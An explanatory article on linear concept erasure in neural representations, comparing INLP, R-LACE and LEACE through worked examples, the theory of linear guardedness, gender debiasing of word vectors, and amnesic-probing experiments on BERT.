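# Linear concept erasure: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE as tests of what a model uses

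## What it means to erase a concept from a model's representations

Linear concept erasure edits a neural network's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers erase concepts to test whether a network relies on the property, and to keep a system from acting on it. The three main methods are Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP, 2020), Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE, 2022) and Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE, 2023). "Concept erasure" can also mean stopping an image generator from drawing something or deleting knowledge from a model's weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in the second sense in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Linear concept erasure edits the vectors that pass through a model and leaves its weights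 unchanged.

### Vectors, directions and projections

At each layer, a language model turns a word or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, embedding or activation. The list usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept, written Z, is a labelled property of the input.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) illustrates erasure with four points in two dimensions. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the first coordinate plus the label.

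A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space, and the classifier's output depends only on how far along that direction a point lies. In this example, weights of −1 and 1 give the second coordinate minus the first, which equals the label Z, so a linear classifier can predict Z perfectly.

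The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. The cross-covariance is the table of covariances between each coordinate and the label. For the same four points, it is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The class averages give the same information. The +1 points average (0, 1) and the −1 points average (0, −1), so the classes differ, on average, only in the second coordinate.

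A projection is a linear map that sends chosen directions to zero. Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves two points at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), with one of each label in each place, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell the labels apart. This projection is orthogonal, meaning that each point moves perpendicularly onto the line that remains. An oblique projection moves the points at another angle. For instance, replacing the second coordinate with the first sends the points to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This also erases Z completely, but the mean squared distance the points move is 1 instead of 2.

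The direction to flatten has to be chosen with care, because flattening the one a perfect classifier uses may not fully erase the concept. The classifier above uses the direction (−1, 1). Flattening that direction moves the four points onto a diagonal line, at (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), with alternating labels. The old classifier can no longer separate the labels, but a new one with its threshold between the first two points gets three out of four right.

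### What a probe shows

Most evidence about what representations contain comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's representations without changing the network. If a probe on some layer predicts part of speech well above chance, that layer carries information about part of speech. Later layers may or may not use that information, and Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that probe accuracy is no evidence either way.

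Part of the problem is that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels. These precautions help to establish that the information is in the representations, but they cannot establish that the model uses it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could detect a concept that could not have helped the model with its task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset they kept only the pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, about 70,000 of them for training. Because tense never varied in this data, it could not help an encoder choose an answer. They trained several sentence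 encoders on these pairs, then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83% of the time, depending on the encoder, while always guessing the same tense would score 50%. Results were almost the same, 80 to 83%, for encoders trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the encoders. In a companion experiment on the full dataset, Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, and probe accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A representation can evidently retain information from earlier training that the current task doesn't require.

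Transformers, the network design behind current language models, show a similar gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which bracket opened last. Probes could estimate the nesting depth from the internal vectors, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link that carries information from an opening bracket to its closing bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1. The depth-removal result is weaker evidence of disuse than the tense experiment, because further interventions in the paper suggest that the attention step itself uses the depth directions.

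*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a true/false probe on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model with nine billion parameters. It breaks the probe's direction into finer-grained features and switches off groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answer flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

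### Two reasons to erase

If a probe cannot settle whether a model uses a concept Z, one can remove Z from the model's representation and see how its performance changes, a procedure Elazar and colleagues call amnesic probing. They reason that if the model uses Z for a task, removing Z should make it worse at that task. If removal changes little or nothing, Z contributes little to how the model solves the task. In their example, they take the vector a language model has computed for the word "ran", remove the information that "ran" is a verb, pass the edited vector to the layer that predicts words, and compare the predictions before and after.

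A drop in performance after erasure is evidence that the model used the concept, but only if the edit removed the concept and little else. To treat unchanged performance as evidence that the model did not use the concept, we need the edit to have removed every form of it that the model can use. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution that the model may produce the same behaviour in another way.

More formally, Belrose and colleagues say that if no classifier of a given kind can predict Z better than a constant guess, the model cannot use Z either, provided that kind of classifier is expressive enough compared with the model. This condition is hard for linear classifiers to meet, because a deep network can compute far more than a linear function of its vectors. The case for a linear edit rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from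 the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. If a network stores a concept that way, removing the variation along the right directions should remove the information about the concept that the network uses.

The second purpose is debiasing. A company that screens job applications may not want its classifier to take gender into account, even if doing so would improve its accuracy on the training data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that the last layer of a neural classifier is linear, so it cannot base its decision on gender if gender is not linearly readable in the vectors that enter it. They also warn that a classifier that is blind to gender in this sense is not necessarily fair by standard measures that compare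 error rates between groups, although the two correlated in their experiments.

For either purpose, the edit has to remove the concept while leaving the rest of the representation as intact as possible. Zeroing the whole vector would remove the concept, but it would also erase everything else the vector encodes and make the model useless.

### Removing gender by hand

An influential early attempt to erase a concept came from work on debiasing. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News. Arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies because the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

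To find gender in the vectors, they chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences did not line up exactly, partly because words have several senses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). So they computed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among the ten. Write this gender direction as $g$, scaled to length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector $w$ that lies along $g$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

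$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

The dot product $w \cdot g$ measures how far $w$ points in the gender direction $g$. Words with gender in their definition, such as "queen" and "father", kept their component in that direction. A further step adjusted pairs like "he" and "she" so that every neutral word was equally far from both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affected how gender-neutral words related to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

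Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this survived the edit. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, going by the original vectors, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors recovered the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before the edit. Gonen and Goldberg explain that the edit leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. For example, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

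Their classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its 88.88% accuracy does not by itself show that a linear classifier would have succeeded. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a linear classifier on a different set of word vectors. After they removed ten hand-picked directions, each a difference between gendered words, the classifier still told male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. After they instead removed ten directions learned from labelled examples, accuracy was 54.4%. Both methods removed the same number of directions, so the first left more gender information because its directions were picked by hand.

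### Linear guardedness

A standard for successful erasure therefore has to cover every linear classifier, including those nobody has trained yet. The standard in use is linear guardedness, which requires that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. The literature has two versions, which define "better" differently.

Ravfogel and colleagues measure accuracy. Take vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with labels $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and let $r$ be the eraser, the function that edits each vector. The edited vectors linearly guard Z if, for every linear classifier $h$,

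$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : h(r(x_i)) = z_i\} \;\le\; \max_j \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : z_i = j\}.$$

The left side is the share of examples the classifier labels correctly, and the right side is the share in the largest class. If 60% of the words lean male, no linear classifier may label more than 60% of them correctly.

Belrose and colleagues measure loss, a number that expresses how bad a prediction is, given the true label. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a loss above the average of their two losses. Plotted against the prediction, a convex loss has the shape of a bowl. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The loss that corresponds to accuracy is not convex, because it jumps from 1 to 0 as a score crosses the threshold. In this version, writing $X$ for a randomly drawn representation, guardedness means that for every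 non-negative convex loss $L$,

$$\inf_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,r(X) + b,\; Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\; Z)\big].$$

The left side is the lowest average loss that any linear predictor, with weights $W$ and offset $b$, can approach, and the right side is the lowest that a constant guess can approach.

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss exactly when all classes have the same average vector, or equivalently, when every entry of the cross-covariance is zero. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over the class is at least the loss of that one output. If all classes share an average, that output is the same for every class, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely,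 if the class averages differ, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

Representations can meet the convex-loss standard but fail the accuracy standard. For example, class A could have points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the points meet the convex-loss standard. But a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly, and the accuracy standard allows only half. A nonlinear rule based on the product of the two coordinates classifies all four correctly.

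When one class is rare, a representation can also meet the accuracy standard but fail the convex-loss one. Suppose a coordinate takes two values, and the rare class makes up 5% of the cases at one value and 15% at the other. Guessing the common class everywhere is still the most accurate policy, so the representation meets the accuracy standard. But a linear predictor can lower its cross-entropy by giving the rare class a different probability at each value. The convex-loss standard is more practical because one can verify it from averages alone, without searching through classifiers.

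In either version, guardedness is a property of a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a collection of biographies may guard gender overall while a classifier can still recover it among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that in practice the averages come from a sample, so guardedness holds on that sample but can fail on new data. Even when the averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

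## How INLP, R-LACE and LEACE choose what to remove

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE each take a set of vectors labeled for a concept and produce a fixed linear edit that also works on new, unlabeled vectors. They differ in how they choose which directions to remove. INLP removes the directions that trained classifiers use to predict the concept. R-LACE searches for the projection that raises a classifier's loss the most, and LEACE computes its edit directly from averages and covariances.

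One small example is enough to separate them. Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, let N be noise with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of Z, and let the representation be

$$X = (Z + N,\; N).$$

This is the earlier four-point example with its coordinates swapped and with noise that can take any value. The first coordinate is the concept Z plus noise N, and the second is N alone, so subtracting the second from the first gives Z exactly. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the cross-covariance with Z is (1, 0). An ideal eraser would remove Z and keep N.

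### INLP: train, project, repeat

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out*. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors. Call its weights $w$.
2. Flatten the direction $w$ in every vector, using the orthogonal projection $P_w = I - \dfrac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}$.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no new classifier does better than guessing the largest class.

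If the concept has more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class, and one round removes the directions of all of them. The user often fixes the number of rounds in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on the vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model, computes for short biographies.

INLP outputs a single matrix, the product of all the projections. This product is itself a projection because each classifier's weights are orthogonal to those of every earlier one. Gradient training that starts from zero builds the weights by adding multiples of the training vectors. After a round, those vectors have no component along the old $w$, so the new weights have none either. The final matrix therefore removes the directions INLP found and leaves everything orthogonal to them unchanged. Each round requires training a classifier and removes at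 least one dimension.

In the example, the best classifier has weights (1, −1), since the first coordinate minus the second equals Z. Flattening that direction moves each point to (Z/2 + N, Z/2 + N), which makes the old classifier useless with a mean squared change of only 0.5. But the classes still average (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so Z is not guarded. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a new classifier that checks the sign of either coordinate is right 69% of the time. The second round flattens (1, 1), which moves every point to (0, 0). This guards Z but also deletes N, and the total mean squared change is 3, equal to all the variance in the original data.

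A good classifier uses some coordinates only to cancel noise. The second coordinate contains no information about Z by itself, but the classifier gives it a weight of −1 to cancel noise in the first. Projecting out the direction (1, −1) therefore removes some of the harmless second coordinate and leaves some information about Z behind.

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines (SVMs) as their classifiers. An SVM looks for the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary, and removing that direction can leave the classes separable. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* with two datasets that have the same outline and hence the same SVM direction. Removing the direction mixes the classes well in the dataset whose points fill the outline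 evenly, but where the points are bunched up inside the outline, a new classifier can still separate most of them.

### R-LACE: a game between a classifier and a projection

INLP trains each classifier without regard to what the next one will be able to do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead choose the projection by how badly the best remaining classifier performs. Let $\mathcal{P}_k$ be the set of orthogonal projections that flatten $k$ directions, and let $\theta$ be the classifier's weights. R-LACE sets up the minimax game

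$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_{i} \ell\big(z_i,\; \theta^\top P x_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The classifier's side of the game lowers the loss by changing $\theta$, and the eraser's side raises it by changing $P$. The user picks $k$, ideally the smallest value that pushes the loss as high as it will go.

With squared error as the loss, the exact solution to the game is to project out the direction of the cross-covariance between the vectors and the label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$. In the example this direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, N), which contains no trace of Z, with a mean squared change of 2. The least-squares classifier that INLP would train has weights proportional to $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. These weights generally point in a different direction from $\Sigma_{XZ}$,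 and Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. INLP's loop does reach the optimum if each round removes the direction with the greatest covariance with the label, instead of the best predictor.

For classification losses there is no such formula, and the search is hard because the set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is not convex. The average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the projection that flattens the first coordinate with the one that flattens the second gives a matrix that halves both. R-LACE avoids this problem by enlarging the set to its convex hull, called the Fantope, which also contains matrices that shrink directions part of the way, as long as the total shrinkage adds up to $k$ directions.

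The algorithm then alternates between three steps:

1. Adjust $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Adjust $P$ slightly to raise it.
3. Move $P$ to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

At the end, R-LACE rounds $P$ to a true projection. This seems to change little, since in a run with $k = 6$, $P$ had almost fully flattened six directions before rounding and left the rest almost untouched.

This is slow and not guaranteed to converge. On word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations. After every 1,000 batches, they froze $P$, trained a new classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They then kept the $P$ with the highest loss. The loss did not settle smoothly during training, but in every experiment they found a $P$ that limited the classifier to the accuracy of always guessing the largest class.

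### What the equal-means theorem requires of an eraser

*LEACE* replaced the search with a theorem. The previous section gave the idea in words: if all classes have the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. In symbols, for any weights $W$, offset $b$ and convex loss $L$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(WX+b,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]+b,\,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[X]+b,\,Z)\big].$$

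The first step holds because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality), and the second because the class averages are equal. The last expression is the loss of a constant guess.

The converse follows from cross-entropy loss. At the best constant guess, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class $j$ is minus the covariance between $X$ and the indicator $Z_j$, which is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for all other examples. If that covariance is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

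Equal averages and zero cross-covariance are the same condition, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) \;=\; \Pr(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

As long as every class has some members, the left side is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average.

Now take any eraser of the form $r(x) = Px + b$. Its output has cross-covariance $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$ with the concept. So it guards Z if and only if

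$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

$P$ has to map every direction that appears in the cross-covariance to zero, but it need not remove any others. A concept with two classes has only one such direction, the difference between the two class averages, and a concept with $k$ classes has at most $k-1$.

In the example, the condition means that rank-one R-LACE must remove the direction (1, 0), whether the loss is squared error or cross-entropy.

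Two simpler methods also satisfy the condition. Mean projection, proposed by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, subtracts one class average from the other and removes the resulting direction with an orthogonal projection, which requires no training. Outliers can pull an average away from most of its class, and a classifier may then still be fairly accurate after the projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also describe a version that uses a multidimensional median and has a guarantee on the number of misclassifications, but computing the median exactly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions.

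*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, then removes the top few. Removing every direction with nonzero covariance guarantees guardedness. For a binary concept coded as a single number, SAL is identical to mean projection.

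One result in that paper seems to contradict the theorem. On word vectors labelled by gender, removing SAL's top direction did not affect a linear classifier's accuracy, but removing the top two cut it to 50.2%. This would happen if the vectors were not centred first and each gender had its own 0/1 column. The top direction would then mostly reflect the average shared by both classes, and the second would reflect the difference between them.

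### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Many matrices satisfy $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE picks the one that minimises the mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(X)-X\rVert^2$. Let $S = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ be the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have variance 1 and no two are correlated. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Let $Q$ be the orthogonal projection onto the directions in $S\,\Sigma_{XZ}$. Then

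$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) \;=\; x \;-\; S^{-1} Q\, S\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Reading the formula from right to left gives the steps, shown here with their results in the example:

1. Subtract the average and whiten. The average is already zero, and whitening turns (Z + N, N) into (2Z + N, −Z + 2N)/√5.
2. Project onto the directions that covary with the concept. There is only one, (2, −1)/√5, and the component of the data along it is exactly Z.
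3. Unwhiten. The component becomes (Z, 0) in the original coordinates.
4. Subtract it from the original vector, which leaves (N, N).

The mean squared change is 1, half that of mean projection, just as in the four-point example.

For a binary concept the formula simplifies. Writing $\sigma$ for the cross-covariance, now a single vector, and $\mu$ for the overall average,

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) \;=\; x \;-\; \frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\sigma}\;\sigma.$$

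The fraction is, up to scale, the score of the least-squares classifier. So LEACE measures the concept along the classifier's direction, (1, −1) in the example, and subtracts it along the difference between the class averages, (1, 0). INLP measures and subtracts along the classifier's direction, while mean projection does both along the difference between the averages.

Earlier work assumed that an eraser should be an orthogonal projection, because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the space that remains. That is true once the remaining space is fixed. But guardedness fixes only the directions to flatten, and leaves open where the points should land. In the example, any map that sends (Z + N, N) to (cN, N) flattens (1, 0) and guards Z, whatever the number c. The mean squared change is

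$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z+N-cN)^2\big] \;=\; 1+(1-c)^2.$$

The orthogonal projection has c = 0 and a mean squared change of 2. The change is smallest at c = 1, which is LEACE. LEACE keeps the noise in the first coordinate because it can be recovered from the second. More generally, LEACE rebuilds as much of each coordinate as it can from the information that does not covary with the concept. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map also minimizes every other squared distance defined by an inner product, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates.

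Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can make vectors longer. For example, LEACE sends the point (0, 1), where Z is −1 and N is 1, to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors grew so much at certain layers of some models that the outputs became undefined. They fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL's orthogonal projection just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices satisfy $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, and so does any weighted average of them.

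The freedom to choose where points land can also be used to protect the main task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) derives an oblique projection that removes the representation's covariance with the concept and preserves its covariance with the main task's label. Unlike LEACE, this projection doesn't keep the distance points move to a minimum. If the true concept labels are available at the time of the edit, points can be moved even less than LEACE moves them. Belrose and colleagues show that the best edit is then to predict each coordinate from the concept label by linear regression and subtract the prediction.

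LEACE takes little compute because it needs only averages and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass without storing the vectors. On BERT's vectors for biographies, it ran about 100 times as fast as R-LACE. It is also easy to build into other methods. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses a differentiable version of LEACE to measure how much two concepts overlap, by erasing one and checking how much harder the other becomes to predict.

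### How many directions a concept needs

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. They based this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They labelled the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she", added 7,500 neutral words, and ran INLP with a three-class SVM, so a single round could remove more than one direction. The R-LACE experiments used the same vectors without the neutral words, as well as BERT's vectors for web biographies with gender labels, with BERT's weights frozen and its vectors reduced to 300 dimensions.

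| Data | Eraser | Amount removed | Linear accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | – | 100% |
| GloVe | INLP | 35 rounds | 49.3% |
| GloVe | R-LACE | 1 direction | about 50% |
| BERT, frozen | none | – | 99.3% |
| BERT, frozen | INLP | 1 direction | 99.0% |
| BERT, frozen | INLP | 100 directions | 53.2% |
| BERT, frozen | R-LACE | 1 direction | 52.5% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be correct for 53.5% of the biographies. In the R-LACE experiments on GloVe, a linear classifier could still predict gender better than chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that mean projection needed only one projection to prevent a linear classifier from predicting gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

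The equal-means theorem explains why one direction is enough. Gender has two classes in these datasets, so removing the direction of the difference between their averages guards gender in the convex-loss sense. Accuracy also fell to chance on these datasets, though the theorem does not guarantee this. INLP makes the averages equal only once the directions it has removed span that difference. If each classifier's direction is poorly aligned with the difference, each round removes only a small part of it.

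Removing one direction can be enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, even when many orthogonal directions each predict it. In the example, (1, −1) and (1, 1) are orthogonal and both predict Z, but neither does after (1, 0) is removed. This doesn't show that the network stores gender along one line, since nonlinear classifiers can still recover it afterwards.

Concepts with more classes need more directions, though far fewer than INLP removes. For a part-of-speech scheme with 18 tags, LEACE reduced the rank of BERT's vectors by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a classifier could still predict tags better than always guessing the most common one. Removing extra directions can also change the similarity between words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared GloVe's similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings. The correlation was 0.373 both before any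 edit and after mean projection, but 0.489 after INLP. They got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, which suggests that INLP's later rounds had little to do with gender.

The number of rounds INLP takes also depends on the choice of coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, study vectors of the form (S + aN, N), where S and N are independent normal variables and the concept is the sign of S. Changing a expresses the same information in different coordinates, and removing a single well-chosen direction always erases the concept. But INLP takes one round when a = 0 and two when a is nonzero. In large-sample simulations, a similar procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with a = 0, and took at least two in all 20 runs at each of the five nonzero values they tried. They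 aim the result at studies that treat such counts as the dimension of a concept, including recent work on video models.

Whitening removes this dependence. On whitened data $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the identity, so the least-squares classifier points along the difference between the class averages, and INLP with that classifier would erase a binary concept in one round. Undoing the whitening afterwards gives exactly LEACE. Steering is a related technique that adds or removes a fixed direction in a model's activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing the direction is equivalent to LEACE when the data are centred and white.

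## Testing whether a model relies on a concept by erasing it

In amnesic probing, a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the model used the erased concept, because almost any edit does some damage. Elazar and colleagues added two controls to deal with this. With them, the test has five steps:

1. Train a probe on the unedited vectors. If it cannot predict the concept, there is nothing to erase.
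2. Erase the concept at one layer and check that a newly trained probe now fails.
3. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors and compare its performance with the original.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this random-direction control does as much damage, the drop is no evidence that the model uses the concept.
5. Attach the true label to each edited vector and retrain the output layer. If performance returns in this gold-label control, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the edit also removed something else.

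A model can pass the gold-label control even if the edit removed more than the concept. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained layer may use the label to make up for other lost information.

### Six linguistic properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran the test on BERT, using INLP to erase concepts from the vectors that enter the word-prediction layer. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time. The dependency label in the table is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The coarse part-of-speech scheme has 12 tags and the fine one has 45.

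| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | With label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
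| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although a probe could detect them with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage and no longer need them at this one.

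Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Probes were least accurate on the dependency label, yet removing it reduced word accuracy the most. The properties rank in the same order by drop in word accuracy as by the number of directions INLP removed, so the size of the edit may explain part of their apparent importance.

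The gold-label results need a higher benchmark than 94%, because retraining with the label improves even the unedited model by 3 to 4 points. By that standard, performance recovers fully for coarse part of speech but falls about 5 points short for fine part of speech and more than 20 points short for dependency labels.

In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words, as it does in training, with 57% accuracy. Removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it to 54.6%. Removing phrase boundaries now changed accuracy by 1 to 2 points. For dependency labels, both INLP and the random control removed 820 directions from vectors with 768 coordinates. Accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases, which is evidently what BERT scores when its vectors contain no information.

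### A rerun with smaller edits

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the visible-word experiment for three of the properties and added mean projection and LEACE as erasers. Each cell below gives word accuracy after erasure, then accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
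|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

Removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses them. This is partly because of how the control counts directions. For dependency labels, the rerun used 779 random directions, enough to remove all 768 dimensions. INLP's directions overlap, so it removed slightly fewer. With edits this large, the comparison gives little evidence about the concept, whatever the result.

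Mean projection and LEACE passed the random-direction control for all three properties, but their effects were much smaller than INLP's. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, and fine part of speech became the most important of the three properties. Returning the label brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% after LEACE, but only to 87.1% for dependency labels after INLP. BERT does seem to lose something specific when these properties are removed, though far less than the INLP experiments suggested.

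When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse part of speech with LEACE, accuracy fell mostly on function words. It dropped by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and by 60 on conjunctions, but did not drop on nouns or verbs. The samples seem small, since a single word shifts some of the scores by several points.

The choice of eraser also affects where in the network a concept seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP's damage was greatest at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although probes predict part of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

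### Erasing the concept at every layer

Later layers can rebuild what an edit removes at one layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studied Pythia-70M, a small language model that had memorized several texts, and removed the direction a probe used to recognize memorized text at the fourth layer. The probe's measure of the difference between memorized and other text fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at that layer but had partly recovered by the sixth, and the model kept reciting the texts.

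Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, applies LEACE at every layer to prevent this. An edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later one, so erasers fitted on the unedited model could fail. The procedure therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, edits the vectors, passes them through that layer, fits a new LEACE edit on the results, and so on. INLP cannot be used this way because its damage accumulates until the output is gibberish.

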